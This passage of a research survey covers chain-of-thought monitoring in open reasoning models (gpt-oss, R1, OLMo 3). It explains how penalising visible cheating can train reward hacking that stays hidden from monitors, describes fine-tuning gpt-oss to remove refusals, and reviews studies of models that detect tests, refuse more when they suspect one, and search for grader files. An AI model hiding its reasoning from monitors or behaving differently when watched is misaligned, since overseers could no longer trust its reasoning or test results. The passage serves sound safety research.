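At medium effort both models matched the 79.8% that DeepSeek reported for R1, and the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has about a sixth of R1's parameters. OpenAI reduced memory use further by storing most of the weights at about 4 bits each. At 16 bits, a common precision, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes and need at least three data-centre processors instead of one.

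A researcher sets the reasoning effort by writing a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. Higher levels produce longer chains of thought on average. Researchers can compare these levels using the same weights and question, so that only the typical amount of reasoning changes. No level turns reasoning off, so gpt-oss does not allow the comparison that Yan and colleagues made with Qwen3.

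The models use a message format called harmony, which gives every message a role. When instructions conflict, the system message takes priority over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. The model's output goes into three channels: "analysis" for the chain of thought, "commentary" for calls to tools, and "final" for the answer. A monitoring program can therefore pick out the reasoning reliably, even when the model pauses to use a tool. OpenAI tells developers to delete the reasoning from earlier turns in longer conversations. An experiment that leaves it in, or that skips the format, tests the model under conditions it was not built for.

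The gpt-oss models follow system prompts better than the original R1 did, but not perfectly. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message contained an instruction not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make the model write it anyway. gpt-oss-120b followed the system message 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Safety researchers can expect gpt-oss-20b to break a rule or role set in the system prompt fairly often.

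Like Qwen3, the models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, though OpenAI adds a separate usage policy.

### What OpenAI says it did

In the model card, OpenAI says it decided "not to put any direct optimization pressure on the CoT" (chain of thought) of either model. Its launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), says it "did not put any direct supervision on the CoT". OpenAI gives the same reason in both: its research had found that reading the chain of thought helps to detect misbehaviour, but that a model punished for bad thoughts could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. OpenAI hoped developers would build monitoring systems for gpt-oss and researchers would study how well such monitoring works.

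OpenAI says it did not train the chain of thought directly, so it may contain invented facts, language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, or information that the model was instructed to keep out of its answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to filter or summarise the chain of thought before showing it to users.

In an example from OpenAI's launch post, a developer tells gpt-oss-120b never to say "5" in any form and to use a decimal between 4 and 5 instead. The user asks what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". In its chain of thought, the model works out that the answer is "five", writes the forbidden word several times and considers how to avoid it. Its answer describes a number just under six, "about 4.73". OpenAI says the model robustly follows system instructions in its output but often disobeys them in its reasoning. One would expect this if training had rewarded obedience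 only in the answer, although OpenAI chose the example.

OpenAI's statement that it did not train the chain of thought directly does not rule out that training shaped it in other ways. OpenAI trained the models in two main stages, SFT and then reinforcement learning. It does not describe the SFT examples, but if they contained chains of thought, the models learned to imitate those, and whoever selected them influenced what the models' reasoning looks like. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. And because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, a reward for harmless answers could change the reasoning too. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statement because the company released neither the training data nor the training code.

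### How a penalty can teach a model to hide

*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, looked at reward hacking in coding tasks, where a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the chain of thought of a reasoning model such as o3-mini and looked for signs of cheating. This could work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. The obvious next step was to make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that training would also discourage cheating.

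Penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its chain of thought can train it to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. Passing earns 1 point, and the model loses 1 point if a monitor finds tampering mentioned in the chain of thought. Honest attempts then earn 0.3 points on average, while tampering earns 0 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the open cheating soon disappears and the model looks more honest. But if the model ever happens to cheat without mentioning it, training will favour that over honest work, and the monitor won't detect it.

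The study also found that a small amount of training against the monitor made the agents more capable and better aligned. These early gains make the penalty tempting for a developer, but the hiding that OpenAI warns about in the model card comes later, when the training pressure is stronger.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains why a model's reasoning should be informative when training does not penalise it. An ordinary chat model asked to think step by step has to keep its steps as polite and harmless as the rest of its response. Reinforcement learning on the answer alone does not require this of a reasoning model's chain of thought, and it favours whatever text best helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer. A plan to cheat would help, so the model has a reason to write it down.

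However, a chain of thought can be useful to a model without being readable to people. R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, was often hard to follow even though DeepSeek didn't reward or penalize its content. Not training the chain of thought directly removes one cause of misleading reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that a monitor will understand the reasoning.

### What other developers disclosed

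Developers differ a great deal in how much they reveal about this part of training.

| Model | Did a reward depend on the chain of thought? |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI says not directly |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, for safety and for keeping to one language |
| MiniMax-M1 | Apparently, through a model that judged whole responses |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Yes, for length, repetition and format |
| Qwen3 | Not disclosed |
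| Llama Nemotron | Not disclosed for the training on chat |

DeepSeek gives the clearest account of a reward that bears on safety. R1's safety reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer, so R1 could lose reward for an alarming chain of thought even if its answer was harmless. DeepSeek did not apply the helpfulness reward to the reasoning, to avoid interfering with it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

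R1's exposure to this pressure was fairly short. The safety and helpfulness rewards applied in less than a quarter of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and each general prompt was scored for only one of the two. DeepSeek found that training longer against its reward models could lead to reward hacking. The pressure is most likely to have affected R1's reasoning about harmful requests. The planted-hint results are probably less affected, because it is not unsafe for a model to admit that it based a quiz answer on a professor's opinion.

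The language reward began earlier, in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

A 1,000-word chain of thought with 900 words in English would earn a reward of 0.9 on an English prompt. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Because it was based on the form of the text, there is no obvious reason it would have trained R1 to conceal an intention.

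MiniMax, another Chinese company, released its open-weight model M1 in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes training that began with problems that fixed rules could check, then gradually added about 25,000 general tasks scored by a reward model. On open-ended tasks, the reward model compared each response with a reference answer and gave a score of −1, 0 or 1. It gave higher scores to long responses whatever the quality of their reasoning, and attempts to correct this before training often failed. MiniMax therefore watched for responses that grew longer without getting better, and recalibrated the reward model whenever this happened.

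MiniMax describes the problem as judging long chains of thought, which implies that the reward model read them, though it doesn't specify what text the reward model received. The training pressure was strong enough that M1 started exploiting the reward. But the documented effect is padding, and nothing in MiniMax's account shows that the reward penalized bad thoughts. M1 would be a good model in which to look for concealment, but the training report is not evidence that concealment occurred.

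The technical reports for Qwen3 and Llama Nemotron don't specify whether the reward models used late in training received the reasoning as input. Some safety researchers have assumed that Qwen trained the chain of thought, on the grounds that an open model from a Chinese company has to meet the government's strict rules on content. This is a guess about motive, and Qwen has published nothing that confirms it. A study that treats Qwen3 as a model with trained reasoning would be relying on that guess.

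Besides rewards, the selection of SFT data can shape a model's chain of thought. DeepSeek and Qwen both filtered the chains of thought they used for SFT, mostly to remove wrong answers and unreadable text. Such filters can favour chains of thought that omit how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model follows a hint to the right answer in two solutions, admitting it in one and presenting a tidy derivation in the other. A filter against apparent guesswork, like Qwen's, might remove the first and keep the second.

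A difference in honesty between gpt-oss and R1 would not show that the safety reward on R1's reasoning was the cause, because the two models also differ in size, data, developer and nearly every step of training. A proper test would train copies of one model with and without a reward on the reasoning. Open weights make that experiment possible, and gpt-oss is a reasonable place to start if OpenAI's account of its training is accurate.

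### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so testing the released version may reveal little about what an attacker could do with it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore retrained it as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning to bring gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

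OpenAI trained the biology version on specialist data and taught it to search the web. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. On external tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

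After cybersecurity training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model's improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, none of the models succeeded without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk beyond what existing open models already posed. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain R1-0528, Qwen3 or Kimi K2 as they had gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. This strengthens the conclusion about added risk. The estimate of how dangerous gpt-oss could be made is less secure, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had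 filtered out of the pretraining data.

As part of that filtering, OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After both models had the same training to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Filtering on this scale apparently had no substantial effect on the abilities the tests measured.

External reviewers, including the evaluation group METR and SecureBio, saw a draft and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment exactly, because it used OpenAI's private training software and some private data, and the company did not release the retrained models.

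### gpt-oss and R1 as teachers

R1's chains of thought had become standard training data for smaller models, and gpt-oss offered an alternative. In *Learning to Reason*, published in autumn 2025, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues at NVIDIA and Dicta, an Israeli centre for language technology, compared the two. They took 300,000 mathematics problems that already had solutions from an updated R1 and had gpt-oss-120b attempt them at its default reasoning effort. They kept the roughly 242,000 problems that both models had answered correctly. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500.

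They then trained two 12-billion-parameter base models separately on each set of solutions. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano had already been trained on R1's reasoning, but Mistral Nemo had not, because it predates open reasoning models. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts was right, and the average response length.

| Student and test | Score, gpt-oss as teacher | Score, R1 as teacher | Tokens, gpt-oss as teacher | Tokens, R1 as teacher |
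|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12,951 | 29,328 |
| Mistral Nemo, GSM8K | 96.4% | 97.2% | 609 | 3,883 |
| Mistral Nemo, MATH-500 | 88.8% | 88.0% | 3,456 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 7,980 | 20,179 |
| Nemotron Nano, GSM8K | 97.0% | 97.7% | 375 | 2,010 |
| Nemotron Nano, MATH-500 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1,350 | 5,931 |

The students reached similar scores with either teacher, but those trained on gpt-oss's solutions wrote about a quarter as much on average. The difference was largest on GSM8K's easy problems, where the other students wrote five to six times as much, and smallest on AIME, where they wrote a little over twice as much. Earlier exposure to R1 did not prevent Nemotron Nano from learning the shorter style.

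Counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds is generous, and could hide a difference in how often a single attempt is right. The two versions of Mistral Nemo differ on AIME by only two problems out of 30. The version trained on R1 averaged 29,328 tokens under a limit of 32,768, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. Every student model trained for the same number of steps on inputs of the same total length, so those learning from gpt-oss's shorter solutions went through their training set about 13 times, by the study's figures, compared with about three times for those learning from R1.

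Shmidman and colleagues measured accuracy and length but did not test honesty. Chua and Evans had found that a model trained on R1's text also acquired much of R1's tendency to acknowledge hints, so the choice of teacher may matter for safety as well as cost. Dicta is releasing the paired solutions, so another team could train a student model on each set and give both models the planted-hint test, though training only on mathematics might pass on little of this behaviour.

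### What the design makes harder

OpenAI did not release the base model, so researchers cannot compare gpt-oss before and after it learned to reason. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reports that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a workaround less than two weeks after the release. His reworked gpt-oss-20b continues text without reasoning first, and could be useful for studying what the model has memorised. But Morris made it by changing the finished model, so it can't show what the network was like before its reasoning training. Any remaining trace of that training would look like part of the original base model.

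The pretraining data is also private, so outsiders cannot check it for test questions, just as they cannot check Qwen3's. OpenAI describes it as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, observed that the company had kept its most valuable intellectual property private.

*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b beat gpt-oss-120b on several tests, including the knowledge test MMLU. In OpenAI's model card, the larger model scores 85.9% on MMLU at low effort and the smaller one 85.3% at high effort, so a mismatch in effort would not explain the reversal. The study ran every model under standardised settings and in unquantised form, without the low-precision storage that OpenAI used. Either choice, or the handling of the harmony format, might have affected the result. Safety researchers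 can check their own setup by reproducing a few of OpenAI's scores before trusting new ones.

The low precision makes the weights harder to edit. The storage format, MXFP4, groups the weights into blocks of 32. Each weight gets 4 bits and each block shares an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. With only 4 bits, a weight can take at most 16 values within its block. Abdelnabi and Salem changed Qwen3's suspicion of tests by adding a small vector to selected rows of weights. In gpt-oss, rounding could wipe out many such changes. A researcher would first have to expand the weights to higher precision, and at 16 bits even the small model takes up about 42 gigabytes. OpenAI used MXFP4 during post-training, so the 4-bit version is the model as trained, not a rougher copy.

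The mixture-of-experts design is harder to work around. In each layer of gpt-oss-120b, a component called the router gives each of 128 experts a score for the current token. The four experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight:

weight of expert i = exp(scoreᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the four chosen experts

If the four chosen experts score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. There are nearly 10.7 million ways to choose four experts from 128, and the choice can change from one token to the next. A steering vector that slightly alters the hidden state may push a different expert into the top four, so a small intervention can have an abrupt effect. This makes it hard to tell whether the vector changed the behaviour it was built for or merely sent the token through other parts of the network.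 R1 and the larger Qwen3 model have the same problem, but Qwen3, unlike gpt-oss, also comes in dense versions.

The attention layers of gpt-oss also make its long reasoning harder to study, because every second layer can attend to only the last 128 tokens, or a few sentences. The receiver heads that Bogdan and colleagues found in R1's distilled models focus on particular sentences from much earlier in the chain of thought. Half of gpt-oss's layers cannot contain such heads, so a search for them would have to exclude those layers, and a comparison with the distilled models would have to account for the difference.

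Methods that only read the hidden states between layers avoid some of these problems. For example, the attention probes in *Reasoning Theater* worked on gpt-oss. In September 2025 the interpretability researcher Andy Arditi released sparse autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b, which can be browsed in Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025). Each divides the model's 2,880-number hidden state into about 131,000 features. They use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. Qwen-Scope's autoencoders allow the same number for every token.

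Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* describes pages that show the chat and non-chat texts on which each feature is most active, along with automatically written labels. Readers can display harmony's special markers in those texts, which helps them tell whether a feature responds to the content of the reasoning or just to the marker that opens the analysis channel. Arditi trained the autoencoders on the finished model, so they can include features that appeared during reasoning training, which most of Qwen-Scope's cannot. But the autoencoders describe only the hidden state, so a researcher still has to trace a feature through the router to find out which experts produced it.

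## OLMo 3 Think: following evaluation awareness through training

Outsiders can observe how R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss behave, but they cannot tell when in training a behaviour appeared. They can with OLMo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025. Ai2 published the training data, code and logs for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, along with checkpoints from every stage. In 2026 several groups used those checkpoints to find out when a model starts to write that it may be in a test.

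### What Ai2 released

Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter base model in three steps. The first used 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. The second was much shorter and concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering. The third used 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. SFT, DPO and RLVR then turned the base model into OLMo 3 Think. The release includes the exact text used in each step and the larger pools Ai2 selected it from. The pretraining pool contains 9 trillion tokens.

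Ai2 also released Instruct models, which answer without a chain of thought, and 7-billion-parameter RL-Zero models, which it trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. OLMo 3 has no switch for turning reasoning on or off, so an experiment like Yan and colleagues' on Qwen3 would have to compare Think with Instruct, which also differ in their training data.

The larger Think model is about as good at mathematics as Qwen3-32B. In Ai2's own tests, its December update scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-32B scored 80.8%, although OLMo 3 had trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Nathan Lambert (2025), who worked on OLMo 3 at Ai2, notes in *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* that a model of this size fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training the original 32-billion-parameter model, however, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024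 H100 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Few universities could repeat that run, so for most of them the saved checkpoints are the only practical way to study what happened during it.

The reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Although the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), some of the rewards came from a language model that judged answers no program could check. Researchers can check the training code to see whether that model also read the reasoning, but Qwen has not disclosed this for its own models.

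### Whose reasoning OLMo 3 learned

Before reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 Think learned almost entirely from text by other open reasoning models.

| Training text | Model that wrote it |
|---|---|
| SFT: most mathematics and code, and precise instruction following | QwQ-32B |
| SFT: chat, safety, and most other tasks | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DPO: chosen responses | Qwen3 32B, reasoning on |
| DPO: rejected responses | Qwen3 0.6B, reasoning on |
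| RLVR | OLMo 3 itself |

The SFT set for the larger model has about 2.25 million examples. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each programming problem, and Ai2 kept those that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. R1's 86,000 or so responses to safety prompts make up about 4% of the set, but OLMo 3 learned how to reason about harmful requests from them. R1 was itself trained with a safety reward that covered its reasoning, so that reward may have indirectly influenced OLMo 3's reasoning.

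Ai2 filtered the reasoning as well as the answers. It removed examples that were incomplete or very repetitive, mentioned other AI developers, or contained reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Ettinger and colleagues list no filter for speculation about being tested.

Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made OLMo 3 worse, which suggested that it had little left to gain from imitation. But Ai2 found that the same responses were useful for DPO when it paired each one with a much poorer response from Qwen3 0.6B. The model then learns from the difference between the two, which can help even if the better response is no improvement on what the model already writes. Ai2 built 200,000 such pairs, about 12,000 of them on safety prompts.

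### A longer run of reinforcement learning

Ai2 released OLMo 3 Think 32B in November, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and let the run continue. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, released in December, comes from the same run after 2,300 steps on the same prompts. Ettinger and colleagues ended the run there because they lacked compute, and they note that scores were still rising. The table gives some of their results by stage.

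| Test | SFT | DPO | OLMo 3 (750 steps) | OLMo 3.1 (2,300 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The safety score rose by nearly 15 points during the extra steps, although safety was not one of the four subjects in the reinforcement-learning data. Ettinger and colleagues do not explain the gain. The model may have become safer in general or better at recognising safety tests.

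In May 2026 Goodfire published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute by Aranguri and Joseph Bloom. The study made the second possibility harder to dismiss. Across about 19 sets of test prompts, newer open models said they might be being tested more often than older ones did, and OLMo 3.1 said so nearly twice as often as OLMo 3. These two models share a base model, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning data, so OLMo 3.1's about three more weeks of reinforcement learning must have caused the rise.

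### Measuring stated awareness at every stage

A study published the following month traced the behaviour back through the rest of OLMo 3's training. It used 444 prompts from the sets Goodfire had used: 100 each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm, in which the model acts as an agent. Nearly all ask for something harmful. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, for a total of 3,552 responses per checkpoint. GPT-5-mini judged each chain of thought using Goodfire's instructions. A response counted as showing evaluation awareness if the judge could quote a passage in which the model considered that it might be under evaluation.

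| Stage | Checkpoints measured | Stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | five, up to step 656,000 | about 1.2% of chains of thought at the end |
| SFT | several | high early on, then slightly lower |
| DPO | one, the only one released | much lower |
| RLVR | ten, from step 50 to step 2,300 | up about 1.5 times on average |

During reinforcement learning, the rate rose most on Fortress, by 2 to 2.5 times. Fortress started with the lowest rate because its prompts are more realistic and give the model less reason for suspicion. The rise was not smooth, but the rates on the five sets of prompts tended to go up and down together, which suggests that training was changing one general tendency rather than the model's reaction to any particular set.

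The 1.2% figure for pretraining needs some care because many early checkpoints could not yet produce a properly closed chain of thought, and by the end only 68% of responses had one. The series also had a gap before the finished base model, which was the starting point for SFT and stated awareness in about 15% of responses. A reader ran the study's code on the checkpoints in between and found that most of the jump came from the step that teaches the model to handle long documents. SFT therefore raised a tendency that base training had already begun to produce, and anyone trying to prevent it by filtering data would have to examine the base training data too.

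Another gap is at the start of SFT, where the first thousand steps brought a large jump. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of models from cbai-eval-awareness on Hugging Face, fills part of it. The set comes from a rerun of the first 100 steps of Ai2's recipe, using the same data in the same order, with a checkpoint saved every 25 steps. Outside researchers could not do such a rerun for Qwen3 or gpt-oss.

In the same discussion, readers questioned the judge because a note in the project's files said that different judge models had scored different stages. Some of the jumps might therefore have reflected a change of judge. One of the researchers replied that the note described an older version and that GPT-5-mini had scored all the published results. A second doubt remains, because many of the passages the judge counted are about a user who may be probing the model's limits, for instance by attempting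 a jailbreak. That suspicion is reasonable when someone asks for instructions for a crime, and it differs from a belief that an AI developer is running an evaluation.

### Why would DPO reduce it?

To explain the changes, the researchers compared the training text itself. They found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data, and had the judge read the responses to them. The share that mentioned a possible test was:

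- 21% of R1's responses, which OLMo 3 imitated in SFT
- 8% of Qwen3 32B's responses, which DPO taught it to favour
- 1.6% of Qwen3 0.6B's responses, which DPO taught it to avoid

R1's text easily explains the rise during SFT. The fall during DPO is harder to explain, because the chosen responses mentioned tests five times as often as the rejected ones. The researchers suggested that training on the chosen responses would still make the model mention tests less, because only 8% of those responses did so, well below the model's 21% after SFT.

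Two readers objected that DPO does not work this way. SFT pulls a model towards the rate in its examples, but DPO responds to the difference between the two responses in a pair. They considered a simplified case in which a response either mentions a test or does not, and nothing else about it matters. Let a be the share of chosen responses that mention a test and b the share of rejected ones. If the two are independent, the DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the model's log-odds of mentioning a test by

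change in log-odds = (1/β) × ln[ a(1 − b) ÷ b(1 − a) ]

where β is a setting that limits how far DPO moves the model from its starting point. The change is positive whenever a is larger than b, whatever rate the model started from. With the measured shares, only the chosen response would mention a test in about 787 of every 10,000 pairs, and only the rejected one in about 147. The other pairs carry no information about it. DPO should then have made OLMo 3 mention tests more often.

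The objection refutes the proposed explanation but doesn't offer another. The readers acknowledged that real DPO acts on whole responses, and that mentions of a test may occur alongside something else that the pairs discourage. Lambert thinks DPO probably led the model to more stable ways of reasoning, and a model that hesitates less may also speculate less about who is asking. The researchers also compared the data for the 7-billion-parameter model but measured checkpoints of the larger one. Ai2 made its final SFT checkpoint by averaging two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates. If the comparison starts from a checkpoint from before the averaging, some of the apparent effect of DPO could come from the averaging.

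The drop may also be specific to these prompts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) measured the same three stages of the 32-billion-parameter model on SorryBench and StrongREJECT, two other sets of harmful requests, also with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Stated awareness was about the same after SFT as after DPO, and much higher in OLMo 3.1. Heidari and colleagues tested both sizes of model on prompts from the honesty test MASK and used a stricter judge. The table gives the share of 3,000 responses in which their judge found any sign of awareness.

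| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final Think model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Stated awareness dips at DPO in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Whether DPO lowers it seems to depend on the prompts as well as the size of the model. The more reliable result is that stated awareness in the 32-billion-parameter model rises during reinforcement learning, which all three studies found.

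### What reinforcement learning changes

Ai2 did not release the responses that OLMo 3 wrote during reinforcement learning, so nobody can yet check whether the ones that mentioned a test earned higher rewards. Heidari and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from measurements inside the model. They computed the direction that separates evaluation prompts from deployment prompts at each training stage. The direction hardly changed after SFT, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the SFT, DPO and final models, where 1 means identical. The base model's direction was noticeably different, at 0.83 for the larger model. The direction also separated the two kinds of prompt better after SFT, and then the improvement levelled off.

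Feng and colleagues looked instead for neurons that behave differently while the model is writing about a test. They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activation in those passages and elsewhere in the same chains of thought, divided by the standard deviation. The number of neurons with a difference of more than one standard deviation grew from SFT to the end of reinforcement learning. Together, the two results suggest that SFT largely determines how OLMo 3 distinguishes a test from ordinary use, and that reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write about the possibility of being tested. This reading is tentative because, within a single stage, the direction was almost useless for predicting which prompts would make the model mention a test.

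Feng and colleagues suggest that a model under reinforcement learning may learn to anticipate what its graders reward, and that thinking about evaluation is a by-product. OLMo 3.1's large gain on precise instructions would fit this explanation, since a program checks those answers and a model scores better if it works out what the program checks for. Something similar seems to happen in closed models. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, described models that reasoned about what the grader would reward and searched for the grader's files. Awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

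### Does stated awareness change what a model does?

A rise in how often a model remarks that it may be under test is not a major problem for safety testing if the model then behaves as it would have anyway. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

Aranguri and Bloom found that open models mentioned a test in about 3% to 6% of responses, and that the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses than in the others. They concluded that evaluation awareness makes models look safer than they are, but their causal evidence comes only from Kimi K2.5 on the Fortress prompts. Hobbhahn reported a similar effect in closed models, which did more covert harm when researchers removed awareness from their reasoning and less when researchers added it.

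Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested the claim more widely and found little effect. They used eight open reasoning models, including R1-0528, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, and four sets of 500 questions on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. They compared answers to the same prompt in three ways:

- They sampled each prompt ten times and separated the responses that happened to mention a test from those that did not.
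- They inserted a sentence about being evaluated into a chain of thought that had none, either at the start or about a third of the way through. As a control, they inserted a sentence of general reflection at the same place.
- They cut a chain of thought just before its first mention of a test and let the model continue, up to 20 times, until it finished without one. As a control, they cut it just after the mention.

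They measured the change in the answers with Cohen's ω:

ω = √ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² ÷ qᵢ

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answers in category i with and without stated awareness. If a model refuses 53% of requests instead of 50%, ω is 0.06. That was the largest effect of inserting a sentence a third of the way through, averaged over the models. Removing mentions of a test gave at most 0.12. In the natural comparison, answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on safety.

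Inserting the sentence at the start had a larger effect, moving answers to the political questions 11.3 points towards taking no position, while the later insertion had almost no effect. Knecht and colleagues infer that a model often settles on its answer early and mentions the test afterwards, so the remark reflects the answer rather than causing it.

Some models differed greatly from the average. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety, and gpt-oss-120b moved 26 points to the left on the political questions while other models moved towards neutrality. Knecht and colleagues used no jailbreaks, so the models rarely did anything unsafe in these tests, with or without a mention of evaluation, and refusals had little room to increase.

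### How both results could hold

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. Suppose a model refuses a blatant request 90% of the time and a subtle one 50% of the time, and noticing a test doesn't change either rate. It mentions a test in 10 of 100 responses to the blatant request and in 1 of 100 to the subtle one. When all the responses are pooled, 86% of those that mention a test are refusals, compared with 69% of the others. The 17-point gap arises entirely because the blatant request produces both more refusals and more mentions of a test. For this reason, the June study of OLMo 3 compared refusals only within Fortress prompts that had produced both responses that mentioned a test and responses that didn't. The gap in refusal rates seemed to widen during reinforcement learning, but it varied so much between checkpoints that the trend is uncertain.

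A second possibility is that something inside the model causes both the remark and the refusal. Feng and colleagues tested this in QwQ-32B, the model that wrote most of OLMo 3's mathematics. They fixed the neurons most associated with writing about a test at their average level in the rest of the reasoning. Stated awareness had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and the prompts, and fixing 5,000 neurons cut it to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, fixing more neurons also reduced refusals. This happened even on questions where the model had not mentioned a test, so the loss of the remark cannot explain the drop there. On those questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

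They then repeated the intervention without changing the neurons' contribution to a known refusal direction. By comparing the two versions, they separated the part of the fall in SorryBench refusals that came through this direction from the rest.

| Source of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of the text about a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons' direct contribution to refusal | 48–57% |
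| Other internal changes, including weaker unstated awareness | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper bound, and its margin of error includes zero. So the sentence about a test has very little effect in this model, as Knecht and colleagues found elsewhere, even though the model can still refuse more often in responses that contain it, as Aranguri and Bloom found. The result also supports the concern that an edit meant to reduce a model's suspicion, as in Abdelnabi and Salem's steering experiment on Qwen3, may weaken its refusals directly. It does not resolve the conflict between two experiments on QwQ-32B. When Abdelnabi and Salem made that model less suspicious, it carried out fewer harmful tasks, whereas Feng and colleagues' intervention made it refuse less. The first team measured tool calls and the second measured refusals, but the direction of the effect evidently depends on the method.

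Unstated awareness could also explain why deleting mentions of the test changes so little. Knecht and colleagues often needed several attempts to get a chain of thought without such a mention, and frequently reached their limit of 20, possibly because the awareness persisted. Montoya and colleagues found that the type-hint habit of their model organisms persisted even without the mentions. Experiments that edit only the text would miss the influence of unstated awareness.

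Finally, the word "awareness" covers thoughts that go with different rates of compliance. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined Qwen3-32B on Fortress and separated responses in which the model supposes that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from those in which it supposes that the user is testing its boundaries. The first kind complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than the second, though both refused more often than responses with no such remark. These links are only correlations. A study that pools the two kinds will get an average that depends on their mix, which varies with the prompts.

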